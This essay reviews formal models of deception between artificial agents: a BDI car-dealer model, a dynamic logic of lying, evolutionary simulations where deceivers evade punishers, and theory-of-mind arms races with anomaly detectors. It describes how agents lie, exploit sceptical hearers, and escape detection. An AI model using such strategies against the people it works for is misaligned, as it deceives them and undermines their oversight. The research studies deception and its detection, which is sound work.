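The pseudocode in the same paper handles this case differently. A dealer that gives up on deceiving picks an answer that wouldn't lead the buyer to believe φ. The only such answer here is that the car didn't pass, so the dealer would lie about the inspection to avoid misleading the buyer about the crash.

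Both ASK rules require the dealer to believe that the buyer is ignorant, which takes more than having no record of the buyer's views:

$$B_d\big(\neg B_b(\psi) \land \neg B_b(\neg\psi)\big) \quad\text{versus}\quad \neg B_d\big(B_b(\psi)\big) \land \neg B_d\big(B_b(\neg\psi)\big).$$

In Jason, the first formula requires explicit entries such as `~believes(buyer,safe(bmw))`, while the second only requires queries to fail. A question is usually good evidence that the buyer doesn't know the answer, but a buyer that has already read the crash report may ask to test the dealer.

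RESPONSE2 also affects the source annotations. If the dealer honestly says that the BMW is unsafe and the buyer distrusts the dealer, the buyer stores `safe(bmw)[source(dealer)]`. Under another of the model's rules, an agent infers that the source of a belief holds that belief, so the buyer concludes that the dealer believes the BMW is safe. This fits the buyer's assumption that the dealer is lying, but an auditor who read only the annotation would think the dealer had called the car safe.

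### Misled by an honest answer

Sarkadi and colleagues call the outcome of their first case "unintended deception" and regard it as their most significant result. They conclude that a sceptical attitude can harm the hearer and help a speaker deceive without trying to.

The name is debatable, since most definitions of deception require intention. The dealer wants the buyer to believe φ, but it chose its answer expecting the buyer not to. The outcome is common in the model. A cautious dealer always gets the belief it wants from a sceptical buyer that distrusts it. It fails only if the buyer trusts it and θ is still too low for it to lie. The same thing happens to credulous buyers whose trust is below 0.25.

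All of this depends on RESPONSE2, which turns distrust into belief in the opposite. In standard Jason, a buyer whose SocAcc test rejects a message discards it and learns nothing. A buyer that treated distrusted answers this way would stay ignorant about ψ and wouldn't conclude φ:

| The dealer's answer | Buyer trusts it | Buyer distrusts it and believes the opposite | Buyer distrusts it and ignores it |
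|---|---|---|---|
| ψ (a lie) | believes ψ, concludes φ | believes ¬ψ | has no view |
| ¬ψ (honest) | believes ¬ψ | believes ψ, concludes φ | has no view |

We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose that α, β and γ are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This is an arbitrary assumption, but it allows a comparison. The buyer then reaches the false conclusion φ with the following probabilities:

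| Dealer and buyer | Distrustful buyer believes the opposite | Distrustful buyer ignores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| cautious, sceptical | 75.3% | 0.3% |
| cautious, credulous | 25.3% | 0.3% |
| reckless, sceptical | 76.4% | 8.9% |
| reckless, credulous | 41.3% | 16.3% |

Sceptical buyers do far worse than credulous ones if they believe the opposite of any answer they distrust. If they ignore those answers instead, they do as well as credulous buyers against cautious dealers and better against reckless ones. The harm therefore comes from believing the opposite, and being hard to convince is harmful in itself only because the buyer also ignores honest warnings.

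Believing the opposite makes sense only if the answer is more likely to be false than true. If we read α as the probability that the answer is true, a sceptical buyer with a trust of 0.7 believes the opposite of an answer it considers 70 per cent likely. A more sensible buyer might believe the answer when α is at least 0.75, believe the opposite when α is below 0.25, and otherwise believe neither. With a trust of 0.4, this buyer would have believed neither in the first case.

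The kind of dishonesty also affects what a distrustful buyer can learn. A liar says the opposite of what it believes, so a buyer that reverses the lies of a well-informed dealer will usually arrive at the truth. Reversing a bullshitter's answers doesn't help, because the bullshitter has no view on the matter. If an honest dealer says it doesn't know, a distrustful buyer can conclude at most that the dealer is hiding something, which doesn't tell the buyer whether the car is safe.

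### Hearers in a dynamic logic of lying

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, Hans van Ditmarsch also compares credulous and sceptical hearers. They differ in how they handle a statement that contradicts their beliefs, but neither kind assesses the speaker's trustworthiness. He distinguishes truthful, lying and bluffing announcements, using "bluffing" for what BIC calls bullshit. All three have the same effect on the hearer, who can't tell them apart.

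The logic represents this effect as a change to a model made of possible worlds. $R_b$ links each world to the worlds that the hearer $b$ considers possible there. When the speaker $a$ announces ψ, a credulous hearer drops every link to a world in which the speaker doesn't believe ψ, while the speaker's own links stay as they were:

$$R'_b = R_b \cap \big(S \times [\![B_a(\psi)]\!]\big), \qquad R'_a = R_a.$$

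$S$ is the set of all worlds, and the double brackets pick out those in which the speaker believes ψ.

Take a model with two worlds, one in which car c7 is clean and one in which it has crashed. It has in fact crashed. The dealer knows which world it is in, and the buyer doesn't. The dealer says that the car is clean:

| | Worlds the dealer considers possible | Worlds the buyer considers possible |
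|---|---|---|
| before the lie | crashed | clean, crashed |
| after the lie | crashed | clean |

In the crashed world, the dealer would not believe that c7 is clean, so the buyer drops its link to that world. The buyer now believes that the car is clean and that the dealer believes so too. The crashed world has to stay in the model because it is the actual world and the dealer still has a link to it. Simpler logics of public announcements delete worlds, so they can represent someone learning the truth but not a successful lie.

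Now suppose the buyer has read the crash report and considers only the crashed world possible. The same update leaves it with no possible worlds at all. In this logic, an agent in that position believes everything, including contradictions. Van Ditmarsch therefore describes two other kinds of hearer:

| Hearer | If it had no view and hears "clean" | If it believed "crashed" and hears "clean" |
|---|---|---|
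| credulous | believes "clean" | holds contradictory beliefs |
| sceptical | believes "clean" | still believes "crashed" |
| belief-revising | believes "clean" | gives up "crashed" and believes "clean" |

To model the hearer who revises beliefs, the logic also has to specify which worlds the hearer finds more plausible, since this determines what the hearer believes after giving up an earlier belief.

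When the sceptical hearer rejects a statement, it assumes that the speaker is mistaken rather than lying. The buyer with the crash report would conclude that the dealer wrongly believes c7 is clean. Sarkadi and colleagues' sceptic instead assumes that a speaker it distrusts knows the truth and is lying.

None of van Ditmarsch's three hearers would be unintentionally deceived in the first case, because a hearer with no view about the car accepts the honest answer. But all three would also accept a lie. Their policies protect only a hearer that already knows the statement is false, whereas Sarkadi and colleagues study hearers who must decide whether to trust a speaker about something they can't judge for themselves.

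The logic can also model how a lie affects a conversation. In van Ditmarsch's example, a riddle, Anne and Bill are each told a number privately and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. If Anne begins by falsely claiming to know Bill's number, Bill knows immediately that she is lying, because she could know it only if she had 0, and he knows that she has 2 or 4. Anne couldn't have foreseen this, because Bill might have had 1, in which case he would have believed her.

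Suppose instead that Anne truthfully says she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne works out that this could be true only if Bill had 1, so she announces, wrongly, that she knows his number. Bill can now work out that she has 2, because if she had 4, his claim would have made no sense to her. His lie has become true because she believed it. A liar can therefore learn from the hearer's reaction, but the 2019 dealer has no chance to do so because he answers only one question.

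### How deception spreads

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) examines whether deception benefits agents in a society where others copy successful strategies, which a single sale can't show. It simulates populations of 100 agents that share knowledge as a public good. In each game, contributors put in 1 unit each. The game triples the contributions and divides them among all participants, including those who contributed nothing. Agents can also stay out and receive a fixed 0.3.

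Defectors openly refuse to contribute, and punishers make them pay for it. Deceivers don't contribute either, but pretend that they have, so the punishers leave them alone. Agents tend to switch to strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally try one at random. Each simulation began with 100 defectors and ran for 100,000 games. The table gives the average share of each strategy over 1,000 simulations:

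| Strategy | Without deceivers | With deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate without punishing | 0% | 3.2% |
| defect | 0.1% | 32.4% |
| stay out | 0.1% | 18.7% |
| pay into a fund for punishment | 0% | 2.6% |
| punish defectors individually | 99.8% | 13.3% |
| deceive | not available | 29.5% |

These figures are from the weaker of two settings for how strongly agents copy success, but the stronger setting gave nearly the same results. Without deceivers, individual punishment eliminated almost all free-riding. Once agents could deceive, deceivers and defectors together made up more than 60 per cent of the population.

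Deceiving has a cost in these simulations, which stands for the mental effort of keeping up the pretence:

$$n \times (1-t) \times (1-\mathit{skill}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents to deceive, and $t$ is the level of trust, the share of the population that isn't openly defecting. Deceivers look like cooperators, so they raise $t$. If every defector became a deceiver, $t$ would be 1 and this cost would disappear. As in the 2019 model, deceivers do best where trust is high.

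Further versions of the game included interrogators, who give up some of their payoff to question other agents and punish the deceivers they find. Cooperation recovered when decentralised agents investigated both defection and deception case by case.

The agents in these simulations have no belief bases and send no messages. Deception is a strategy with a cost and a payoff, so the results can't show whether lies spread more easily than bullshit or half-truths. They do suggest that punishing only visible misconduct gives agents a reason to hide it.

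### Anticipating distrust

The dealer in the 2019 model takes the buyer's distrust into account when it calculates θ, but when it simulates the buyer's reasoning, it assumes that the buyer will believe whatever it says. If it simulated the sceptical buyer's actual rule, it would find that an honest "unsafe" would lead the buyer to believe that the car is safe, so it could deceive the buyer by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues note that deceivers who deliberately exploited sceptics would need a higher-order theory of mind than the model provides. A buyer that anticipated this trick would believe the honest answer, and a dealer that anticipated that response would go back to lying.

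*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) studies escalation between deceivers and investigators with an Evolutionary Deception Game, in which the two sides have different levels of theory of mind. Investigators have to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. In the simulations, dominance cycles between the two sides, with each side's advantage lasting only until the other moves up a level. Population size and the strength of social learning also affect which strategies dominate.

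Agents can learn similar behaviour. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, a buyer reveals its preferences to a seller through its actions. Both agents reason about each other's reasoning and aim only to maximise their rewards. The buyers, who are the deceivers here, learn to act in ways that reveal less about what they want, and the sellers learn to reinterpret or discard what they see. A seller that discards a suspicious signal behaves like the buyer who ignores an answer it distrusts. One that reinterprets the signal is closer to RESPONSE2, but it learns its interpretation from experience instead of assuming the opposite.

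Reasoning more deeply about an opponent doesn't always help an agent. *Between prudence and paranoia* simulates a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender offers a receiver a share of a sum and the receiver accepts or refuses. When the players' levels of theory of mind are well matched, deep reasoning produces both successful deception and reasonable scepticism. But agents that reason too deeply relative to their opponents become paranoid and lose trust and reward. This is a more general version of the sceptical buyer's mistake, since in both cases the hearer suspects a deception that isn't there.

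An agent that reasons less deeply than its opponent can't correctly infer the opponent's intentions. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) proposes that such an agent look for anomalies instead. A buyer may be unable to work out what a dealer is planning but still notice that the dealer isn't behaving like any kind of dealer it knows. But if the buyer's detector reacts to small anomalies, it will also accuse honest dealers who are merely unusual.

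People seem to reason about each other's beliefs only to a limited depth. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (2025), Top, de Weerd and colleagues had participants play a variant of rock-paper-scissors with 24 actions arranged in a circle. A player scores by choosing the action one step ahead of the opponent's. Before each choice, one player signalled an action, and could then take it or choose another. Players mostly lied, although cooperating was faster and earned more points. They usually reasoned no further than second-order theory of mind, which covers what the opponent believes about the player's beliefs. The dealer from 2019 stops one level below this, so many human buyers could anticipate a trick that it can't.
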